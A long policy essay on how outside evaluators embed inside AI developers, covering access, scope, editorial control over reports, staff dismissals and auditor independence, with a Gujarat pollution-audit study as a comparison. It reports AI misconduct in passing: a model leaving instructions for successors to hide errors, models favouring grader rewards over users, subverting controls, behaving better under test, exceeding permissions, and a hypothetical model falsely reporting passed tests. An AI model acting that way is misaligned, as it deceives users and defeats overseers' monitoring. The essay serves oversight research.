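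Evaluators had usually tested a model's final *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, September 2026) argues that such a test could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on things that no test of the model will reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it.

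Apollo's November agreement with OpenAI addresses these problems in part. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They are looking for *subversion*, meaning attempts by a model to defeat the methods that keep it, or its successors, under control. The agreement lists four claims for them to test:

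- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert controls.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

We already have some reason to doubt the first claim. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors from users. Earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI found that models can come to favour what their grader prefers over what users ask for, and do so more as training continues. To study such a change, Apollo has to compare checkpoints from different stages of training. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo question intermediate checkpoints and to supply relevant code, datasets and training records, including the available reasoning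 and rewards.

The third claim is that something never happened, so checking it requires a different kind of access. Suppose a model attempts subversion in one of every 10,000 sessions. If Apollo reads 1,000 sessions chosen at random, it has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing. It would need to read about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one attempt. If OpenAI supplied records from only one team or one month, even 30,000 sessions might miss a problem that occurred elsewhere. An evaluator can therefore choose its own methods and still be unable to support the conclusion, because the developer chose the records.

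OpenAI's plan for METR covers a narrower subject but leaves METR considerable freedom within it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that OpenAI did not intend, in the company's largest run to date of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR will be able to sample checkpoints, the output of OpenAI's monitors, and records of the model's attempts at tasks. According to OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes, METR can set its own priorities and revise its searches and experiments within the chosen run and the agreed resources. The two had also reached a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitoring system.

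The other two assessors do work closer to quality control. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly so that OpenAI's researchers can make improvements, but it will also publish what it learns. This looked a lot like contract work to thezvi. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after the later stages of training, ITPro reported. Both could make OpenAI's models safer, but neither has the job of judging whether a particular model is fit for release.

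### Who decides what

The table covers the three arrangements with the most detailed published terms. "Undisclosed" means the companies and evaluators have not made clear who decides.

| Decision | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR (first assessment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Undisclosed | Agreed in advance; the two sides now dispute the terms | Fixed as OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
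| Scope | METR can report on risks, incidents and practices; who sets each question is undisclosed | Four agreed claims, but OpenAI and Apollo disagree on how much they cover | Misaligned behaviour in that run; METR sets priorities within it |
| Methods | Undisclosed | Apollo, using tools and computing power from OpenAI | METR, within agreed resources and safety arrangements |
| Access | Anthropic, which gives employee-like access with three exclusions | OpenAI, which can withhold material on agreed grounds | Agreed between them; who settles a dispute is undisclosed |
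| Duration | Undisclosed | Four months by agreement | Undisclosed |
| Risk threshold | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Training | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Release | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |

The developer makes the decision in each of the last three rows. Each company sets its own risk thresholds in a safety policy that it can rewrite. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, dropping an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. An evaluator can measure a risk against the policy but cannot hold the developer to a version it has replaced.

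Evaluators have the most influence over methods, which is valuable because a developer that controlled the tests could choose ones its model was sure to pass. But the terms on scope and access in the table limit this influence. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, according to UA.News. It agreed not to withhold material just because it was unfavourable. This promise is useful but hard to check, since an unfavourable training record will often also contain trade secrets, which OpenAI can withhold.

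### A serious fault one week before launch

Suppose Larch has given an evaluator the same terms Anthropic gave METR. A week before Larch plans to release a model, the evaluator's staff search the records of Larch's internal use of the model and notice that it sometimes reports that software has passed its tests when the software has failed them.

The evaluator can insist on the access Larch has promised. It looks through more records, questions the engineers and runs its own tests. By Wednesday it has found the fault in 40 of 2,000 sessions, or 2 per cent. It may now want to know whether the model's design explains the fault, but the promised access doesn't cover architecture, so it can only ask Larch to make an exception.

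On Thursday the evaluator asks Larch to postpone the release for three weeks, correct the fault and let it test the corrected model. Larch's head of safety accepts the figure of 2 per cent but considers it tolerable because customers can check the results themselves. The two sides now agree on the facts but not on the threshold, which Larch sets. As a compromise, Larch offers to patch the model on Friday and release it on Monday as planned. The evaluator can begin testing the patch over the weekend but cannot complete the two weeks of testing before the release.

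The evaluator can still report what it found. If Larch had signed the White House accord, the report should also reach a committee of Larch's board. The committee can stop the release, but the accord does not oblige it to follow the evaluator's advice. The evaluator can tell the public that Larch released the model with an unverified patch, but the report will probably appear after the launch, because writing it and reviewing redactions take time. If its contract allowed, the evaluator could also alert the European Commission.

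Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, the same week could go worse. The evaluator would first have to show that the model and the fault fell within the agreed claims. A false test result might qualify as evidence of subversion, or Larch might call it an ordinary error. Suppose the best witness is an engineer who is not on Larch's list of approved contacts. If she approaches the evaluator, the evaluator must involve Larch before discussing anything of substance with her. It can then publish what she reveals only with Larch's attestation or independent proof. If the approval takes two days and the attestation another two, more than half the week is gone. Larch will have launched the model by the time the evaluator can prove much, even though it has not blocked the investigation.

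In *First National Maintenance*, the Court at least required talks about a decision's effects to take place at a meaningful time. A clause that postponed a launch for a fixed number of days after a serious finding would give an evaluator comparable protection. Larch's first evaluator had a ten-day clause of this kind, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced one.

OpenAI faced a real decision of this sort in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release. OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results unacceptable and stopped the release itself, seven weeks before the four assessors signed their agreements.

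The episode suggests that developers don't always put the launch date first. But much depended on OpenAI's own judgement. If its managers had found the results tolerable, no agreement with an evaluator would have stopped them, and they can bring the model back without an evaluator's consent. Outside pressure may still have affected them. After the break-in at Hugging Face and the ban on Fable, another accident could have cost OpenAI much more than the sales from one release.

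### The dispute over Altman's pledge

In September, Altman endorsed employee-like access for assessors, a standard that OpenAI's agreements do not meet. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints from Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale. In her reading, the assessors have very narrow access, only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said that someone who can speak only to approved colleagues does not have the access of an employee.

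Von Arx is mainly concerned that evaluators will miss problems they do not know to ask about. Conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots, and internal messages might show that engineers are worried about something outside the agreed claims. A list of approved contacts is the most harmful restriction here, because a developer that has not noticed a problem can hardly list the people who know about it. The developer could also leave someone out because they know too much, and the evaluator might never find out.

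OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, stressed that the company was sharing some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

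Her point has some weight. An evaluator with deep access to one training run may reach a firmer conclusion than one who has access to the whole company but time to examine very little of it, since six people can read only a limited number of Slack messages. But this supports scoped access as a useful method, and Altman had promised something broader, so the critics are right about the pledge. Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* reports that Transluce, one of the four assessors, had also said its access did not match an employee's.

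By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing publicly over the scope of the pilot. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Elbadil reported that one of OpenAI's technical employees replied that this part was the full training run of a frontier model he called GPT-Next.

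Both statements could be true. Developers train a model in several stages, so what OpenAI's employee regards as a complete run might be a single stage to Meinke. But even a complete run would leave out much of what Apollo announced in November. Training records can help test whether the model had an incentive to subvert controls, but they reveal little about whether models attempted it later, when OpenAI's staff were using them. Nightingale's researchers warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

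The quarrel also exposes a weakness in any agreement of this kind. Apollo and OpenAI agreed on four claims, but someone has to interpret them, and the party that holds the records can act on its own interpretation while the other side complains. A union in the same position could go to the labour board or, under many contracts, to an arbitrator. Apollo took its case to social media, which it could do because OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo explain the limits of its work in public. That concession now looks more valuable than it did in November.

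### How far an auditor relies on the company's word

Two evaluators could mean very different things by "employee-like access" or "scoped access". *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, offers a more exact way to compare audits. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI companies. The paper defines four *AI Assurance Levels*. At higher levels, the auditor depends less on the company's honesty and can be more confident in the audit's conclusions.

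At Level 1, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time with limited access, much as outside testers already did when the paper came out. The auditor has to trust much of what the company provides. At higher levels, the auditor sees more of the company and checks more for itself. Level 4 requires continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Governments might want that much certainty before relying on an audit to enforce a treaty.

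Auditors with different degrees of independence could test OpenAI's claim that its models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The least independent auditor would read OpenAI's summary and question the staff who wrote it. A more independent auditor would search the original records. An even more independent one would check that the records were complete, perhaps by comparing them with data on how much computing power OpenAI's machines had used. The most independent auditor would also need safeguards in case the company had altered both the records and the computing data.

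METR's earlier work for Anthropic relied heavily on information the company supplied. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. It could compare this information across sources and with its own tests of Claude models. The access METR gained in October 2026 is an improvement because its staff can now look for records that nobody thought to send them. They still cannot see everything, and they use systems that Anthropic runs, so they have to trust that what they see there is accurate.

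Apollo's position at OpenAI is harder to place. It can question checkpoints itself, which gives it stronger evidence than a company's description of them would. But it depends on OpenAI to choose the employees and supply the records, so even if it relied very little on the company's word about one training run, it could rely on it almost entirely for everything else. A single level for the whole arrangement would hide this difference, so an evaluator could make its report clearer by giving a level for each conclusion.

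The levels also measure only confidence. An auditor at Level 4 might prove that a model was dangerous and still have no power to stop its release. A government can ban a model on very thin evidence, as many security experts thought had happened with Fable. Better evidence would still make the power to block a release safer to use, because officials would have to guess less.

Brundage and colleagues recommended Level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The higher levels depend partly on tools that do not yet exist, such as reliable ways to confirm what a company's computers have been doing without exposing its secrets.

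## Who controls what evaluators publish

An evaluator that cannot stop a release, like Apollo in its quarrel with OpenAI, has to rely mainly on going public, so it needs the right to publish more than it needs most other terms. Developers want *editorial control*, a say over a report's content that can range from removing a customer's name to blocking the whole document.

### How a report puts pressure on a developer

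A critical report hurts a developer only if other people act on it. Suppose Larch's evaluator publishes what it found about the model's false test reports. A bank that uses the model to write software may switch to a rival. Investors may offer less for Larch's shares, and engineers may leave or press their managers to fix the fault. Lawmakers can call the evaluator to a hearing.

METR and Redwood published their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in 2026. About a month later, on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about it, which METR also published. The break-in also contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher whose warnings caught lawmakers' attention, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The testimony and the resignation were responses to the break-in at least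 as much as to anything an evaluator wrote.

Investors are a less reliable audience. METR published its study of Anthropic's research on 5 November, and the company planned to sell shares to the public later that month. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Investors may find that pace attractive even if it alarms safety researchers. Publication probably works best when the finding is carelessness, which puts everyone off, and less well when the finding is that a model is dangerously capable, because customers pay for capability.

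### The October negotiations

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. On 5 October, both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, one person said. A week later, Anthropic announced terms that gave it no veto over METR's findings.

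The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry their secrets to rivals. One of the people described two safeguards under discussion: having employees watch the evaluators at work, and temporarily barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from the others. Supervision would make it much harder for an engineer to speak frankly to an evaluator. The restriction on working at other developers would further limit who could evaluate each company, in a field that already has few evaluators.

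Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, but would remove confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Neither reply quite contradicts Reuters' sources, who were describing what the companies had wanted a few days earlier.

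Anthropic's rule for newcomers has a reasonable purpose, because people who have never worked inside an AI developer may misread what they find. But new evaluators have the least reputation to bargain with, and Anthropic controls their promotion to the higher tiers, so they have a strong incentive to write a first report that Anthropic will like.

Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but almost everything an evaluator learns inside an AI developer is confidential. The clause can therefore let the developer block publication of the evidence, while the evaluator remains free to state its conclusions. In September more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a public letter asking that evaluators have independent control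 of their findings and protection from retaliation.

### One finding under four sets of rules

Suppose the evaluator that found false test reports in 2 per cent of Larch's sessions has traced the fault to a feature of the model's architecture. An engineer has also mentioned over lunch that her managers have known about the fault since March. Whether the evaluator can publish the rate, the cause or the engineer's remark depends on which of four sets of terms it signed.

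| Terms | The rate | The cause | The engineer's remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer approves the report (Anthropic's new evaluators) | Needs approval | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Developer can remove any non-public information (METR's November study of Anthropic) | Developer can remove it | Developer can remove it | Developer can remove it |
| Developer can remove set categories (METR's embedded team at Anthropic) | Published | Developer can remove it | Published, unless it falls into a category |
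| Developer can remove confidential information, and remarks need confirmation (Apollo at OpenAI) | Published, unless confidential | Developer can remove it | Needs an attestation or independent proof |

If Larch has to approve the report, the public may read that the model "occasionally" misstates results, or may read nothing. It is better if Larch can remove evidence but the evaluator can still publish its overall conclusion and disclose that Larch removed evidence for it. Readers would then learn that the fault was serious, but not how often it occurred.

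The third set comes from Anthropic's October agreement with METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes narrow categories of information that Anthropic can remove. These match the limits on METR's access, so they include model architecture. METR can describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. A reader of the Larch report would therefore learn the rate and probably the date, and would know that the evaluator had found a cause it could not disclose.

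Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. If OpenAI declines to attest to something an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal and how it limits the report. Under such terms, a reader might learn that Larch had declined to confirm a fact about the fault's history, but could only guess that the fact was embarrassing.

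It is reasonable to want confirmation, because the engineer may have confused this fault with another one. A newspaper would also want a second source before printing her remark. But Larch holds most of the records that could serve as that source. If the evaluator finds an email from March that mentions the fault, it no longer needs the attestation. If it can't access the relevant emails, Larch can keep the remark out of the report by doing nothing.

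### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has used its freedom to publish over several rounds of review with the same developer, Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6's own actions might contribute to a catastrophe. METR discussed the report with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and asked for more information on over two dozen points.

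METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's removal of five passages from the public version. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security. METR thought that publishing any of the five would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. METR (2025) had likewise found the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report justified on balance.

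METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included the other private information Anthropic had shared with it. A developer can avoid a visible redaction by leaving an awkward fact out of its report from the start, and a review of redactions alone will miss the omission.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it doubted that Anthropic's tests could detect a model with harmful goals, because such a model might recognise that it was being tested. It also objected that Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had asked them whether Claude Opus 4.6, with better supporting software, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought so.

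Five of the 16 had originally given other answers, and Anthropic contacted them afterwards. In its March review, METR wrote that all five had then changed their minds, and worried that they might have felt pressure to do so. By May, Anthropic had told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct result was 15 negative answers and one missing answer. METR treated the miscount as a significant issue in its review of Anthropic's later report on automated research. METR had repeated the same mistake in its own review two months earlier, which shows how easily an error can pass from a developer's summary into an independent review.

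A correct count would not have helped Anthropic much, because the most sceptical answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would all have ticked it. METR accepted that the risk was very low only because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated an important field of research.

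Anthropic revised the argument in its sabotage report in response to METR's draft review, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. One of these objections was that Anthropic did not explain clearly which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. For the later report, METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result. Both times, METR recommended that readers use its review of the original text over the updated one. If METR had published only the update, Anthropic's original argument would have looked stronger than it was.

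Anthropic could have vetoed both sets of reviews but made little use of that power. METR rephrased one minor point in the March review to reveal less about how the model's training differed from its predecessor's, and Anthropic removed nothing from the May review. This is encouraging, but readers never see vetoed reviews. METR had some protection because Anthropic let it say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. METR said it wanted to limit future publication review to redactions, and its embedded team got such terms in October.

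METR had also tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The four companies gave METR non-public evidence about the risk of their own AI agents acting against them, and METR wrote a private report for each company. METR said the companies could approve which of their non-public evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control. At the top of the public report, METR stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

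### The November report and its missing evidence

METR could not make the same statement about its November study of Anthropic's research. The study appeared three weeks after METR gained employee-like access, but it came from a separate project that had begun earlier, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR submitted about 100 pages. He regretted how much of the best evidence Anthropic then removed, but accepted this as necessary to get the report.

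METR still published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the speedup. METR also published employees' estimates of their own productivity, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Those using the most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Such self-reports are weak evidence, as METR had argued about the earlier survey.

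The redactions weakened the forecast more than the measurement. METR reported no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR also wrote that its view of them had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers therefore know that the question is difficult but cannot work through it themselves. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German METR's statement conceding that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

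Readers can infer more from a redaction when the developer redacts sparingly. Suppose a fifth of the evidence in a report would embarrass Larch, and Larch removes 80 per cent of it. If Larch also removes 60 per cent of the harmless evidence, only a quarter of its redactions hide something embarrassing. If it removes just 5 per cent of the harmless evidence, four fifths of them do. Narrow categories for permitted redactions therefore help readers even when Larch abuses them, because each redaction is more likely to hide something embarrassing. Readers can infer very little from any single gap in a report like the November one.

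### The dismissals at OpenAI

While the companies were negotiating over publication, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. The company gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

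Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean OpenAI suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang did not describe such a conversation, but warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October. Its research leaders said an investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information, in a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had described in their public letter. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said they forgave good-faith mistakes, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*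 quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further than that.

These accounts are more compatible than either side's conclusions suggest. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have told it something that OpenAI's policies did not allow him to share. OpenAI could also have enforced a rule against him that it would not have enforced against a less critical employee. Outsiders cannot tell whether either happened without the evidence from the investigation. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, so one of the fears that the three shared did not come true.

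The dismissals also affected the employees who stayed. CNBC quoted Balesni as saying that former colleagues feared OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An engineer who doesn't know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious choice is to avoid evaluators altogether. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the three cases by publishing examples of what its staff may tell an evaluator.

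Evaluators need these conversations mainly for leads. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data. An engineer willing to talk might have told them on the first day which records were missing and which official explanations her team did not believe. Evaluators can use such tips to decide where to look, then publish only what they find in the records.

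A developer has reasons to restrict such conversations even if it has nothing to hide. Engineers may pass on rumours or outdated facts, and they may not realise that two harmless details together reveal a training method. The evaluator may also soon be working for a rival. Apollo's attestation rule deals with inaccurate information by controlling what Apollo can publish. It does little about revealed methods or work for rivals, because Apollo's staff will still have heard the secret, so OpenAI also restricts whom they can approach.

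### Trade secrets, security and the public's interest

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the November redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what was causing the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about.

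His argument is convenient for Anthropic, but it may well be correct. It applies much better to methods than to results. Larch's rivals would gain little from knowing that its model misreports 2 per cent of its tests, but a great deal from knowing how Larch made its training twice as efficient. Evaluators can therefore publish most findings about faults and incidents without helping a developer's rivals much. Protecting a developer's secrets does conflict with publishing the evidence when the method is the evidence, as it was for METR's forecast, because nobody can judge whether progress will continue without knowing what is causing it.

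Security only partly justifies redacting evaluators' reports. Evaluators are smaller than developers and may be easier to steal from. In 2026, METR disclosed two incidents in which attackers stole a key for using publicly available models and later probed its public systems, although METR believed they reached nothing sensitive. But redacting a published report doesn't protect the unredacted notes on an evaluator's computers. Developer-issued laptops, such as those Anthropic gave METR's team, address that risk more directly. Redaction does help when a report might show hackers how to get past a safeguard, but the developer could usually avoid that risk by fixing the flaw before publication.

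Where the method must stay secret, someone other than the original evaluator could check the conclusion. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and thinks lawmakers should want to see METR's full report. A second evaluator could read the full text under the same confidentiality rules and publish whether it agrees. In either case the public would still rely on experts, but on more than one group. Anthropic could also agree to release the removed passages after a year or two, when rivals would gain less from them.

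None of these rules would cover the changes that evaluators make to their own reports. METR and Redwood adjusted the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, the report had lost nothing important to their conclusions. But Reuters reported that they also told readers they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted and edited the report. An evaluator with a legal right to enter would have had much less reason to worry about that.

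## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

According to CNBC, METR worried about future invitations even though it took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. A commercial auditor would also worry about its fee. It can become lenient without a bribe or even a hint from the client, because it knows the client may hire someone else next time.

Suppose Larch hires an auditor for each new model, and the auditor makes a profit of $250,000 on each review. The chance that Larch will rehire the auditor is 90 per cent after a mild report and 50 per cent after a harsh one. Once rehired, an auditor that keeps writing mild reports will do ten more reviews on average, for a total profit of $2.5 million. A harsh report lowers its chance of earning that money by 40 percentage points, so reporting harsh findings honestly costs the auditor about $1 million in expected profit.

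Larch can also get a lenient audit even if every auditor is honest. If three of them sincerely disagree about how dangerous a fault is, Larch will probably hire the one who thinks it least dangerous.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Some of the best evidence on how to correct this comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit, and many of them hired and paid private firms to do it. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the state regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

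In practice, the audits were close to worthless. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but visiting a typical textile plant three times and analysing the samples cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. The regulator didn't trust the reports and hardly used them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them.

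Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants that needed an audit from a private firm in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 2009 and 2010, they put 233 plants chosen at random under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

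- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
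- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

The colleges also measured pollution at some plants under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect to be checked. Those auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, a plausible range that still allowed the plants to pass. Only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings were in that range.

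Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution. Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

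The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70 per cent of the time when it found a plant at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time when a plant was only slightly above it. Accurate audits reduced pollution where the regulator was willing to act on them, and most AI evaluators don't report to anyone with the power to impose such penalties.

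Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, central payment at a higher fee and repeat measurements only as a bundle, so nobody can say how much each contributed. When the accuracy bonus began a year later, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the bundle because every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, leaving no randomly chosen group without the bonus for comparison.

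They had reasons to expect the parts to work badly alone. An auditor nobody checked could take the higher fee and still invent readings. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business, whatever the colleges found. A reformer who copies only the cheapest part of the bundle therefore can't count on the same results.

The researchers tentatively estimated that the package cost $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cleaning up, and produced $7,300 in benefits. They warned that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit each year under both the old and new rules, so better auditing did not increase filing.

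### An inspector's freedom to choose targets

Alongside the audit experiment, the same researchers tested the regulator's own inspections (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate at a group of plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly better than before.

Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. They found that when officials choose which plants to inspect, half get less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expect to be dirtiest may get ten. In their simulations, inspections that officials targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on their model of how plants and officials behave, so it is less certain than the experimental result. In an earlier version of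 the paper (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014), they estimated that the average inspection in the group with random visits cost plants about half as much as an ordinary one, because random visits were less likely to catch an extreme polluter.

In one of the two experiments, auditing improved when plants could no longer choose their auditors. In the other, extra inspections achieved little when inspectors could not choose which plants to visit. This suggests that someone other than the AI developer should choose the evaluator, and that the evaluator should decide what to examine. If an engineer mentions that a training run went badly, for example, the evaluator should be able to examine that run right away. Random sampling is a slow way to find a rare and serious fault, though it is still the best way to estimate how common a known fault is.

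The freedom to choose whom to inspect also lets an inspector spare some firms. The regulator in Gujarat targeted polluting plants better than chance, but it still had poor information about which plants were polluting. An AI evaluator may start with less information, because much of what it knows about where to look comes from the developer.

### Anthropic's payments to Accenture

Anthropic announced on 18 September that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would work inside Anthropic to evaluate its models. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) cites Accenture's experience of how businesses and governments use AI as a reason for the choice. That experience should help Faculty find faults that customers would run into. It is less obviously useful for detecting whether a model has tampered with its successor inside Anthropic, because customers would never see the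 tampering.

Anthropic said it was paying for the work because the task was urgent, and that money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Until then, it plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

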